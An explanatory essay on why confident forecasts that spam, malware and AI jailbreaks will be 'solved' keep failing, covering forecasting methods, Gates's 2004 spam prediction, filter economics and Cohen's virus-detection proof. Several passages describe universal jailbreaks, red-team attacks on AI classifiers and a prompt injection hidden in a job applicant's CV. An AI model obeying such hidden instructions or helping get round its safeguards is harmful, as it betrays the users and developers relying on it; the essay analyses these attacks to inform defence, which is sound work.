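# Why confident forecasts that adversarial problems will be solved keep failing

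## What does it mean to forecast that an adversarial problem will be solved?

An adversarial problem is one that persists because people watch the defences against it and change their behaviour to get round them. Junk email is the most familiar example. Others are malicious software, advertising fraud, automated sign-ups on websites and, since the arrival of chatbots, attempts to make AI models help with things their developers forbid. People who know these problems well have repeatedly forecast that a fix was close. To judge such forecasts, we need to distinguish several meanings of "solved", because two people can agree on every fact about junk email and still disagree on whether it has been solved.

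### Bridges and locks

Bridge engineers have to estimate the load from traffic, wind and the weight of the deck. Bridges have fallen because somebody estimated it wrong, but nobody is searching the design for weaknesses to exploit. Once engineers understand one way that bridges fail and build against it, every later bridge benefits. Burglars, by contrast, can buy a new lock, take it apart and look for a weakness its maker missed. If they find one, the lock protects less than it did before, even though no part of it has changed.

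The mathematician Norbert Wiener used two devils to illustrate this distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). His "Augustinian" devil is the disorder of nature, which may take all our resources to uncover but doesn't change its policy to confuse us. His "Manichaean" devil is an opponent who wants to win, and who hides his policy and changes it when we start to work it out. Wiener argued that a physicist can succeed on the strength of his best moments because nature won't exploit his worst ones, while a chess player may lose a game through one mistake against an alert opponent. People who defend computer systems face the same risk as the chess player, since an attacker can exploit a single mistake.

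Past progress predicts less when there is an opponent, because the opponent can react to each fix. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that essentially all methods for finding patterns in data assume that the source of the data does not react to the analyst. Spammers and fraudsters do react, and a filter's performance can fall quickly after release. Suppose a developer collects last year's attacks and builds a filter that stops 99 per cent of them. That figure is accurate for last year's attacks, but releasing the filter gives the attackers a reason to change their behaviour. A company can therefore publish rising scores while its customers suffer as much as before.

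Forecasters can still predict something more modest than a solution, because some defences make every later attack harder, and that gain can last. The line between adversarial and natural problems is also not perfectly sharp, since bacteria become resistant to drugs without any plan.

### Three meanings of "solved"

A forecaster may mean that the problem will be eradicated, so that the attack no longer works or no longer occurs in practice. The forecaster may instead mean that the problem will be contained, meaning that attacks continue but the harm that reaches people is tolerable and the running cost is acceptable. Displacement is easily mistaken for either outcome. Attacks decline where defenders blocked them because the attackers moved to another target or method.

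Public health officials have had to define similar terms. The Carter Center, an American foundation that runs disease programmes, uses "eradication" only for a permanent worldwide reduction to zero, after which no measures are needed. "Control" means fewer cases, with the measures still running and still being paid for. In computing, "eradication" has to be a little looser, since a protective design must stay in place, but its owners need not keep adjusting it to new attacks. Almost any problem can be called controlled if nobody gives a number. A conference report published by the CDC, the American public health agency, says that control is a relative term and that people who use it should put a number on it.

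In an invented city, fraudsters paste their own payment codes over the ones on parking meters, and four hundred drivers a month pay them instead of the city. The mayor forecasts that the city will solve the problem within two years, and hires inspectors who check every meter daily. Two years later, ten drivers a month lose money at the meters, and the inspectors cost £60,000 a year. The fraudsters have also begun targeting private car parks, where 250 drivers a month now fall for the same trick.

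The mayor's forecast was false if "solved" meant eradicated, because the fraud still works on ten people a month. It was true if "solved" meant contained at the city's meters, provided the city regards ten victims and £60,000 as tolerable. Someone who considers displacement would call it half true, because losses at the meters fell by 97.5 per cent but the number of drivers this gang defrauded fell only from 400 to 260. The mayor can accurately quote the first figure, and an opponent can accurately quote the second.

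An adversarial problem is harder to solve when attackers can go elsewhere. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* lists, as one sign that a disease can be eradicated, that the germ needs humans to complete its life cycle. A germ that also lives in animals can survive in them even when no people are infected. Similarly, people who attack computers for money can often find another victim.

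### Detection, and separation by construction

A fix by detection tries to tell hostile inputs from legitimate ones and block the hostile ones. Spam filters, virus scanners and many of the monitors around AI models work this way. A detector can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking something innocent, which is a false positive, and a stricter setting usually reduces the first error but increases the second. Even small error rates matter when traffic is heavy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic rebuilt the classifiers, or automatic judges of harmful content, that guard its models. The older system refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and the new one 0.05 per cent. On ten million requests a day, that would be 38,000 refusals compared with 5,000. The older rate, together with the extra computation, had limited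 where the company could use the system. Detection is also difficult because hostile messages have no fixed wording, so a list of forbidden phrases stops only the attackers who use those phrases.

Separation by construction changes the system so that hostile input cannot have its intended effect, whatever it contains. The usual example is the cure for SQL injection, an attack on the databases behind websites. These databases take commands in a language named SQL. A carelessly built site pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a command, so the database may carry out any SQL the visitor includes. Trying to spot suspicious typing would be detection. The site's developers can instead use a parameterised query, which sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for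 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained that the database engine can then never interpret that text as an instruction. The developers no longer have to guess what attackers will type next, which puts them roughly back in the bridge engineer's position. But separation by construction closes only the route its designers had in mind, protects only the sites that adopt it, and needs a system in which somebody can draw a firm line between instructions to obey and data to handle.

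### The inside and the outside view

After defining an outcome, a forecaster still has to estimate how likely it is. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that help with this. The first is about the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. The second is about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. The set of similar past cases is the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in it. If 10 of 200 comparable novels sold more than 15,000 copies, the base rate for passing 15,000 is 5 per cent, regardless of the editor's opinion of the manuscript.

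People rely heavily on the details of the case at hand and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky describe scientists and writers who keep underestimating how long a project will take, despite having missed many of their own deadlines. They named this error the planning fallacy. It often occurs even when underestimating carries a penalty, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation. They argued that it happens because planners focus on the parts of the particular project. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a one-in-ten chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Planners could instead ask how long such buildings usually take.

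Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the first habit the inside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and the name stuck. They blamed it for over-optimistic forecasts and linked it to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. Comparison with past cases became known as the outside view. When a planner faces an opponent, the inside view has an extra gap, because the planner's list of possible mishaps cannot include tricks that nobody has invented yet.

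A forecaster who takes the outside view still uses what they know about the case. In an account in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. The forecaster starts with the average for women in her city, then adjusts it on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. For Kahneman and Tversky, the size of the adjustment depends on how well such details have predicted outcomes before. If they have predicted nothing, the best guess is the average for the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky offered this procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

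A base rate for "solved" also depends on how forecasters define the word. Given the same ten past problems, one forecaster might count a single eradication and start from 10 per cent, while another might count six containments and start from 60 per cent. People also disagree about which past problems belong in the reference class.

### The AI terms

Safeguards are protections meant to prevent misuse by keeping an AI model from helping with harmful requests. They include training the model to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and rules about who may hold an account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally.

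A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail for the next, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it much more useful to someone with a long project. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

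In a prompt injection, the attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material that the model reads while working on the user's task. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never find out about the hidden instruction.

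Jailbreaks and misuse can occur separately. A professional tester who jailbreaks a model harms nobody, and the AI Security Institute found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. Anyone can also download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Users can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off the monitoring, and the developer cannot recall or repair copies that are already out. So a company could end jailbreaks of its own model and find that misuse had moved to other models.

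### What makes a forecast checkable

No observation would count against the forecast that "jailbreaks will be solved soon." To be checkable, it needs a date, a measure, a threshold and a judge. Forecasters most readily supply the date; in 2004, Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved in two years. A period works better than a single day, because a defence fitted to old attacks looks most effective when it is first released, before attackers adapt.

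Whether defenses have improved can depend on the measure. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, and more than 7 hours in the second. The effort required rose fortyfold, but both systems had a universal jailbreak, so there was no improvement if the measure is whether one exists.

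The threshold for success and the choice of judge matter just as much, as Anthropic's work shows. Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an intermediate version of their defence. The outsiders found five attacks that drew harmful answers to more than five of the target questions, but none that answered all of them in detail similar to an unprotected model's. The defence therefore held if a universal jailbreak must answer every question in that much detail, but failed if it need only draw harmful answers to a majority. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with much effort and automated tools. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody got all eight target questions answered at that level of detail. This is a strong result, though the company that built the defence also ran the test.

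*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI on 29 July 2026, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, and costs across the four differed more than a hundredfold. A forecaster could use the same measure to predict that, throughout 2028, FAR.AI's testers will find no universal jailbreak costing less than $100,000 in the newest model from any of the four developers. That forecast is useful because it can be wrong, but it is still about the cost of an attack. Forecasting harm to people would require counting victims or incidents, which for AI misuse are much harder to count than dollars or hours.

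## Was spam solved, as Bill Gates forecast in 2004?

Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, made the best-known forecast about junk email at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "Two years from now, spam will be solved," he told a small group at an evening session, according to CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*. Three years later, the London Review of Books dated the talk to 23 January 2004, a Friday, which matches the CBS report, although CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* puts it a day later. His two years ran out in late January 2006.

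Gates's forecast set a deadline but no measure of success, and two versions of it soon appeared. CBS News described a promise of a spam-free world, while a Microsoft spokesman, Sean Sundwall, told Datamation that in a couple of years spam would be down to "a very manageable level".

Gates had some grounds for optimism. In November 2003 he wrote that, according to early reports, Microsoft's new filter was blocking as much as 95 per cent of spam. But the filtering company Brightmail put spam at about 60 per cent of all email in January 2004, up from 58 per cent a month earlier. Gates also knew that his opponents adapted. At the same session, he said he wished virus writers would stick to last year's tricks.

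### Three ways to make bulk mail expensive

Gates based his forecast mainly on changing the economics of email, rather than on better filters. He wanted to require some proof from the sender and described three forms: a puzzle for a person, a puzzle for a computer, and a sum of money at risk. An ordinary correspondent would barely notice any of these requirements, but they would be ruinous for someone sending millions of messages.

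The human puzzle would hold a stranger's email until the sender answered a question that only a person could answer. Some companies already sold such systems, and the programmer Paul Graham, comparing remedies in August 2003, credited them with stopping 99.9 per cent of spam. He also called them rude, because they shift the recipient's chore onto senders, and noted that they delay or lose legitimate mail. A shop that emails ten thousand receipts has nobody to answer the puzzles. In Prince (2009), *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*, the analyst Chenxi Wang explained that large commercial senders had a lot of power and would not accept the scheme.

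Spammers also learned to beat such puzzles, either with software or by getting people to solve them, but the idea might still have worked. A developer replying to a blog post by Palant (2006) calculated that at one cent per solved puzzle, sending 100 million messages would cost a million dollars, far more than most spam could earn. The human puzzle failed mainly because of the effect it would have had on legitimate senders.

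The computer puzzle, known as proof of work, goes back to a 1992 proposal by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor. Before an email goes out, the sender's machine must finish a calculation that is slow to do and quick to check. In the best-known version, the calculation includes the recipient's address and the time, so the sender cannot reuse the answer for anyone else. The sender pays no money, and a person who sends twenty emails a day uses a few minutes of idle computer time.

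Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, tried to calculate how hard the puzzle would have to be. Using industry estimates for mid-2004, they put daily traffic at 47 billion spam messages and 25 billion legitimate ones. They set aside mailing lists, which would need an exemption, and divided the remaining legitimate email by the number of computers on the internet, which gave an average of about 60 messages per machine per day. A workable puzzle had to let those through and still stop the spammers.

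They first imagined a spammer who buys his own computers. Each one costs him about a dollar a day in hardware, electricity and connection, and he wants to make another dollar in profit. Spammers had once charged as much as a tenth of a cent per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if spam became scarce. At that price 2,000 messages earn two dollars, so the puzzle has to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day, which means about 43 seconds of work per message.

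But spammers were already sending much of their mail through other people's insecure computers, where solving the puzzle would cost them nothing. Laurie and Clayton therefore repeated the calculation for a gang controlling a million hijacked machines. To reduce spam to 1 per cent of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to limit the gang to 250 million messages a day, or 250 per machine.

| Who does the work | Emails allowed per machine per day | Computing time per email | Legitimate senders over the equivalent hourly limit |
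|---|---|---|---|
| Computers the spammer buys | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 5% |
| A million hijacked computers | 250 | 346 seconds | 13% |

The last column comes from the records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Most sent very little, and 93.5 per cent were below the average of 60 emails a day. But some sent a great deal, and many switched on their computers, sent a batch of mail and switched off again, so an hourly limit caught them even when their daily total was modest. Laurie and Clayton had hoped for a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest people need and what spammers can manage, but they found a factor of between four and eight.

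Laurie and Clayton's assumption about hijacked machines turned out to be low. According to the London Review of Books, Dutch police broke up a botnet (a network of infected computers under one person's control) of 1.5 million machines in October 2005. By Laurie and Clayton's method, a pool of that size would cut the allowance to about 167 emails a day, each requiring more than eight minutes of computing. Dwork agreed that hijacked machines had made her invention unusable against spam, according to CircleID. Other researchers tried to make it workable by requiring less computing from senders with a good record, but Laurie and Clayton expected such hybrids to be complex and fragile.

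Gates thought the payment method was the most promising and predicted that it would dominate in the long run. Each person would set a price for email from strangers, then waive it if the message came from a long-lost relative or charge the sender if it was spam. This was cleverer than a flat fee, because honest senders would have paid little. In slides for a talk in July 2004, Laurie and Clayton estimated that charging one cent for every email would cost $91 billion a year.

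Wang objected that nobody could collect the money, because spammers could not be tracked down even to receive a complaint, let alone an invoice. Spammers sent their mail from hijacked computers, often through servers in another country, so the charge would tend to fall on the owner of the infected machine. Scott Chasin, the technology chief of an email security company, told CRN that payments could not work until the internet had a reliable way to identify who had sent a message. It had none in 2006. Microsoft and Yahoo were promoting rival systems, but neither was broadly accepted, and CRN judged the payment idea as dead as it had been two years before.

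### A checklist for failed plans

Engineers had seen so many plans of this sort that they kept a joke form for answering them, *Why Your Anti-Spam Solution Won't Work*. The respondent ticks boxes to classify the plan as technical, legislative, market-based or vigilante, then ticks the reasons it will fail. Crocker (2014), writing to a mailing list of network operators, credited the page to the writer Cory Doctorow and thought he had meant it strictly as humour. One copy gives the form's date as about 2000, but that copy also includes a complaint about a bad federal law, and the American law on spam dates from 2003.

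Several boxes on the form apply to Gates's proposals. "No one will be able to find the guy or collect the money" rules out the payment plan. "Armies of worm riddled broadband-connected Windows boxes" is Laurie and Clayton's argument. Other boxes cover damage to mailing lists, the need for everybody to cooperate at once, and the principle that sending email should be free. Most of these objections are about who would have to adopt the idea, who would bear the cost, and what spammers would do next, rather than how clever the idea is.

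A similar earlier list, "You Might Be An Anti-Spam Kook If…", prompted a more serious remark on the blog A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude (2003), which compared inventors of spam cures to people who try to square the circle. They are hard to persuade that a whole class of approaches is hopeless, because they take each objection as a flaw in one design and go off to fix it. The comparison is a little unfair, because squaring the circle is provably impossible and nobody has proved that stopping spam is. The form has stayed in use. In May 2026 a member of an Australian network operators' mailing list asked where to find it again, and Smith (2026), in *OFF-TOPIC*, sent him a link within minutes.

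The form is an imperfect guide to which remedies will work, though. One box reads "Eternal arms race involved in all filtering approaches". That objection was correct, but filtering was still the one remedy that went on to make most people's inboxes usable.

### Graham's filter

Graham (2002) had set out that remedy in *A Plan for Spam*, eighteen months before Davos. He thought it was possible to stop spam. Spammers can get round any other barrier, he argued, but they have to deliver their message, so software that recognises the message will beat them. He told USENIX, a computing association, that he had not invented the technique, but he devised a simple version that worked well, and his essay made it popular.

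He had spent six months writing rules by hand. Looking for the word "click" caught almost 80 per cent of his spam, but the last few per cent were very hard to catch, and each stricter rule blocked more innocent mail. So he let the computer find the clues. It counted every word in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and gave each word a probability:

p = b / (b + 2g)

Here b is the number of times the word occurs in the spam, divided by the number of spam messages, and g is the same figure for legitimate mail. Graham doubled g to bias the filter towards letting mail through, and kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99. If "investment" occurs 120 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones, then b is 0.03, g is 0.0025, and p is 0.03/(0.03 + 2 × 0.0025), or about 0.86.

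When a new email arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them. With only three words the formula is:

P = p₁p₂p₃ / [p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)]

In Graham's own mail, "madam" scored 0.99, "investment" about 0.86 and "shortest" about 0.05. An email with those three words gets a combined score of 0.0426 / (0.0426 + 0.0013), or 0.97. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so the filter would block it, even though "shortest" is strong evidence that an email isn't spam. If the email also contains "sorry", which scored about 0.08, the combined score drops to 0.74 and the email gets through.

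On his own mail, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages. He wrote that filtering present-day spam proved little, because spam evolves and most earlier defences had acted like pesticides that breed resistant bugs. He therefore asked how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how his filter worked. They would have to make their mail look like each recipient's ordinary mail, he argued, which is hard to do while selling something. A filter that users kept retraining would also learn to catch new disguises. He expected the surviving spam to be a bland sentence and a link, which would tempt so few buyers that spammers "will actually stop sending it".

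Spammers found other ways to get past filters. By November 2006, Palant was complaining that they padded their messages with random text, which works like "sorry" in the example above, and put the sales pitch in an image, where the filter had no words to count. His own Bayesian filter had once caught almost all his spam but now caught only about 90 per cent. He could have tolerated that with ten spams a day, but he was getting far more because botnets had made spam so cheap to send.

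### What spam earned and what it cost

Graham's forecast depended on the response rate to spam. He put it at no more than 15 replies per million messages, and reasoned that if filters pushed it lower, fewer businesses would send spam. In 2008 researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and San Diego campuses measured how low the rate could go. They infiltrated part of the Storm botnet and altered the links in its outgoing spam, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the pharmacy site Storm was advertising. The copy let visitors fill a shopping basket but returned an error when they tried to pay.

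Over 26 days the machines they were watching sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, and filters hid most of those. Some 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, which Prince cited as evidence of how little it takes to keep spam going. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails, a rate more than 180 times lower than Graham's upper figure. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since they come from different campaigns and may define a response differently. Still, spam continued even though the response rate had fallen about as far as Graham could have hoped.

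Those 28 orders would have brought in about $2,700. The researchers estimated that they had seen roughly 1.5 per cent of the botnet, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day. Hiring someone else to send 350 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, so a customer paying the going rate would have lost heavily. Most likely, the people who ran Storm also ran the pharmacy campaign and paid almost nothing to send its mail. The researchers warned against generalising from one botnet, but were somewhat encouraged by the thin margins, which suggested that a new defence might make such a business unprofitable.

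Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society was losing about $100 for every dollar they collected. The true ratio may be higher, because the comparison sets American costs against worldwide revenue. The estimates are rough, however. A discussant of the paper, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), put the spammers' revenue at around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67 to 1.

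The cost estimate included both the time people spent on spam that reached them and the technology that kept the rest away. By then, email providers were discarding the overwhelming majority of spam before it even reached a junk folder, as Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) pointed out. Rao and Reiley added that the total would have been much higher without that private spending on technology. Containing spam therefore required continued spending by people other than the spammers.

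### Attacking the business

Some defenders tried to shut down the equipment spammers used. In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets from its servers. By most counts the world's spam fell by half or more almost at once. The drop didn't last, because the computers in the botnets were still infected and their controllers only needed new servers to command them from. Prince reported that by late January 2009 spam was back to about 80 per cent of its earlier level. Later that year the removal of one big spammer cut global email traffic by a third, according to Conversable Economist, but spam continued.

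Stefan Savage, a computer scientist in San Diego, came to think that his field was attacking the wrong thing. In USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage*, he describes reading a history of the drug war, in which governments tried to cut supply without understanding how the trade made money. He saw much the same mistake in computer security, where he thought technical measures had played "minor roles, at best".

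Researchers then looked for the weakest point in the spammers' business by ordering the pills, fake watches and pirated software they advertised. They followed each order through the company that had registered the website's name, the computers that hosted it, the supplier and the bank. Web addresses were easy to replace, at under a dollar each in bulk, and hosting was almost as easy. But a seller who lost a bank needed days or weeks to find another, and might forfeit money that the old one was holding back. The payment records for 76 purchases led to just 13 banks, and three of those handled the money for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

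Owners of the copied brands used this by making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The merchant account named in a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. Researchers tracked 48 such accounts and found that the seller's next order went through a different bank in about 69 per cent of cases, while in 21 per cent no later order succeeded. Sellers of pirated software suffered most, and several announced that they were closing.

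Some pharmacies began telephoning new customers or asking for a scan of a driving licence to weed out investigators. They now had a detection problem of their own, and sometimes mistook real customers for investigators. One affiliate, a marketer who earned commission by sending customers to the pharmacies, complained that only about a tenth of his orders were now going through. Targeting the sellers' banks hurt spammers more than any of the remedies from Davos did, but most of the sellers found another bank.

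### Sender checks and machine-written spam

Gates wanted proof of who sent an email, and that part of his plan eventually arrived. The original design of email provides no such proof. The London Review of Books noted that anyone could fill in the "from" line with any address, including Gates's own. Three standards now deal with this. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM, a descendant of the Yahoo system that had few users in 2006, adds a digital signature. DMARC links both checks to the address the reader sees and lets the owner ask other providers to reject mail that fails.

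For years many senders ignored the authentication standards. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo made them compulsory for bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Bulk senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mailboxes in 2025. These rules came two decades after the Davos talk, and they depended on a few companies that host enough of the world's mailboxes to impose terms on everyone else.

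Where a bank uses DMARC strictly and the receiving provider honours it, a criminal can no longer send email from the bank's exact domain, whatever the message says. This separates forged mail from real mail by construction, but the criminal can still register a similar-looking domain, set up all three standards for it correctly, and pass every check. The checks establish which domain sent an email but not whether its owner is honest, so filters still have to judge that.

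The volume of spam remains large. Kaspersky, a security company, classed about 45 per cent of the world's email as spam in 2025, down from about 47 per cent in 2024. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, though a provider can't easily count the spam that its filter misses and its users don't notice.

Spammers have also started using AI to write their messages. Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers at Columbia University trained a detector to estimate how much of the spam Barracuda caught was machine-written, using mail from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as examples of human writing. By April 2025, the detector classified 51 per cent of the spam as AI-written. The figure depends on the detector's accuracy, but if it is roughly right, part of the case for Graham's method is now weaker. He thought counting words would work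 partly because spammers used a narrow vocabulary, and a language model can reword the same pitch in many ways without spelling mistakes. So far, though, spam's share of email has not risen with the use of AI, and filters now rely on much besides wording, including the sender's record.

### Grading the forecast

If "solved" meant eradicated, Gates was wrong by a wide margin. In 2005, the last full year before his deadline, Chasin's company, MX Logic, found that spam averaged 68 per cent of email. This was down from 77 per cent in 2004, but Chasin doubted anyone would notice the difference in their inbox. A few years later, Microsoft's own researchers put the figure at 97 per cent, as Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. The companies measured different traffic, so their figures don't form a single trend, but all are far from zero.

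The case that spam was contained is much stronger, and people made it at the time. "Yes, I think spam has been solved," the analyst Maurene Caplan Grey told CRN at the end of the two years. She thought filters had made spam manageable, though she did not expect it to disappear. In *Bill Gates was right about spam*, Merill (2008) offered his own inbox as proof. He reported that Gmail had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days, missed none and flagged nothing by mistake. A reader of Palant's blog, who received about 100 spams a day and saw almost none of them, said that Gmail had cured the symptom and that this was enough for him.

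They had a point, because the share of spam on the world's networks doesn't matter to someone who just wants to read email in peace. Forecasts that spam would make email useless also failed. But the results in 2006 depended heavily on the provider. Palant told his reader that Gmail caught only half of Palant's own spam. Merill's claim about mistakes is also hard to accept as it stands, because hardly anyone reads through 19,326 junk messages looking for a legitimate one. Graham had warned in 2002 that users check their discarded mail less as filters improve.

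If containing spam counts as solving it, Gates's forecast was partly right by its deadline of January 2006. Spam was contained for some people by then, but many still lacked that protection. Within a few more years most users of the big email services had it, and they still do, as long as someone else keeps paying for the filtering.

That milder forecast was also much safer than it sounded, because Microsoft was forecasting that everyone would soon have what the best-protected users already had. Laurie and Clayton cite a test from September 2003, four months before Davos, in which the best commercial filters had cut spam to 6 per cent of a user's legitimate mail. Their average user received 45 legitimate emails and 80 spams a day, so a filter that good would have let through about three spams a day. When the improvement reached everyone else, it came through filtering, and the three remedies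 Gates described in Davos had little to do with it. Merill said that the team that had solved the problem for him worked at Google.

Some spam also shifted from advertising to fraud and malicious software. Caplan Grey was not very worried about lottery spam, but was worried about messages that carried malicious software or tricked people into giving up their passwords. By early 2007, the hundred or so spams in the London Review of Books writer's inbox included fake security alerts and share-price swindles as well as phoney pharmacies, and there seemed to be less pornography than before. A filter that stops nearly all advertisements for pills removes most of the nuisance, but one fake message claiming to be from a bank can do more damage than all of those advertisements together. The number of blocked messages is therefore a poor guide to the harm that remains.

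## Why did malware outlast the products that were meant to end it?

Malware is any program written to work against the owner of the computer it runs on. Companies began selling protection against it in the late 1980s, yet by 2007 spammers were sending a lot of malware. A few years before the first of those products, a graduate student named Fred Cohen proved that no such product could be perfect.

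### Cohen's proof

Cohen was studying viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. The obvious defence is a detector that examines any program and reports whether it is a virus. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no such detector can always be right. He assumed that one existed and derived a contradiction:

1. Suppose somebody has built a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
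2. A virus writer puts a copy of D inside a new program, which Cohen called CV, for "contradictory virus".
3. When CV runs, it first uses D to examine CV itself. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs.
4. So if D answers "virus", CV is harmless and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", CV spreads and D is wrong again.
5. D has to give one of those two answers, and both are wrong. The perfect detector in step 1 therefore cannot exist.

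Alan Turing used the same kind of argument in 1936 to prove that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running.

Cohen proved that every detector misjudges at least one program, but not that it misjudges many, or any that people are likely to meet. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) sums up the position as "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". A detector that blocks every program it can't classify will stop CV, but it will also produce some false positives. Cohen pointed out that every virus can be caught by some detector, although every detector can be evaded by some virus. He also thought people might accept a detector that raised some false alarms and missed some viruses if it caught a large number of others.

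The proof also does not rule out defences that work without detection. In his abstract, Cohen (1984) listed the systems that could be protected, such as those that limit how programs and data pass between users. In the journal version, *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) called defence infeasible only "in large classes of systems". Phone makers later limited sharing in a similar way. An iPhone ordinarily runs only software that Apple has approved, and it keeps each app away from the others' files.

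So the theorem can't explain why malware survived. Customers would have been happy with a product that missed one virus in ten thousand, but they didn't get one because virus writers kept changing their programs.

### Signatures and the digital immune system

The first successful antivirus products searched for signatures. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues explained the method in *Fighting Computer Viruses* (Scientific American, November 1997). An expert takes a new virus apart and picks out a signature, 16 to 30 bytes that appear in the virus but not in ordinary software. The scanner looks for those bytes in every file. It rarely raises a false alarm, but it can't recognise a virus that no expert has yet examined.

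That weakness was tolerable in 1997. Virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses and were adding about six a day, but only about 5 per cent of them had ever appeared on the several hundred thousand office computers that IBM researchers were monitoring. Ten viruses caused two thirds of the incidents. Viruses spread on disks that people carried around, so a successful one usually took months or years to establish itself, and an update generally arrived in time.

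Kephart and colleagues expected the internet to remove that delay, and IBM was building what it called a digital immune system to cope. A program on each PC would watch for suspicious behaviour and send a copy of any suspect file to IBM. An isolated computer there would get the virus to infect decoy programs. Other software would compare the infected decoys, extract a signature and write instructions for removing the virus, usually in less than five minutes. The cure would go back to the first PC and then to everyone else.

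Symantec, the largest antivirus company, announced a product based on the system in May 1999, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Symantec Releases Digital Immune System* (1999). IBM's Steve White told ITWeb that it was the first step towards spreading "a global cure for a virus faster than the virus itself can spread". Some competitors thought IBM's talk of an immune system was hyperbole, as *The Internet Strikes Back* reported. But IBM's researchers promised only speed, and never forecast the end of viruses. In the 1997 article, White and his co-authors wrote that viruses would "forever remain in an uneasy coexistence with us", whatever antivirus technology became.

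The products were also too slow, at least against the fastest attacks. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread from server to server without anybody opening a file. Researchers who reconstructed the outbreak estimated that it reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A defence that needed five minutes of analysis before worldwide delivery would have reached most of them too late. Slammer also stayed only in memory, so programs that scanned files on disk could not detect it.

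Antivirus companies also bought or built "heuristic" detectors, which look for suspicious features instead of exact signatures, and for a while these seemed to bring the daily volume of new malware under control. The journalist Krebs (2014) described how criminals then set up "crypting" services. A customer submitted malware, and the service repeatedly disguised it and tested it against the antivirus products on the market until none recognised it. Anyone who opened a malicious attachment in the first 12 to 24 hours of a mailing would very probably get no warning. Cohen had observed that for any given detector, some virus can get past it, and these services sold such viruses to order.

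### Two famous claims, and what their authors said

Microsoft's best-known claim about malware came from Jim Allchin, a co-president, in a conference call on 8 November 2006 about its new operating system, Windows Vista. *Allchin denies Vista won't need anti-virus* (Furber, 2006) quotes him as saying that his seven-year-old son used Vista and "doesn't have an anti-virus system on his machine". Allchin added that parental controls locked the machine down, so the boy could download things only from places his father had approved. But people remember him as saying that Vista would not need antivirus software.

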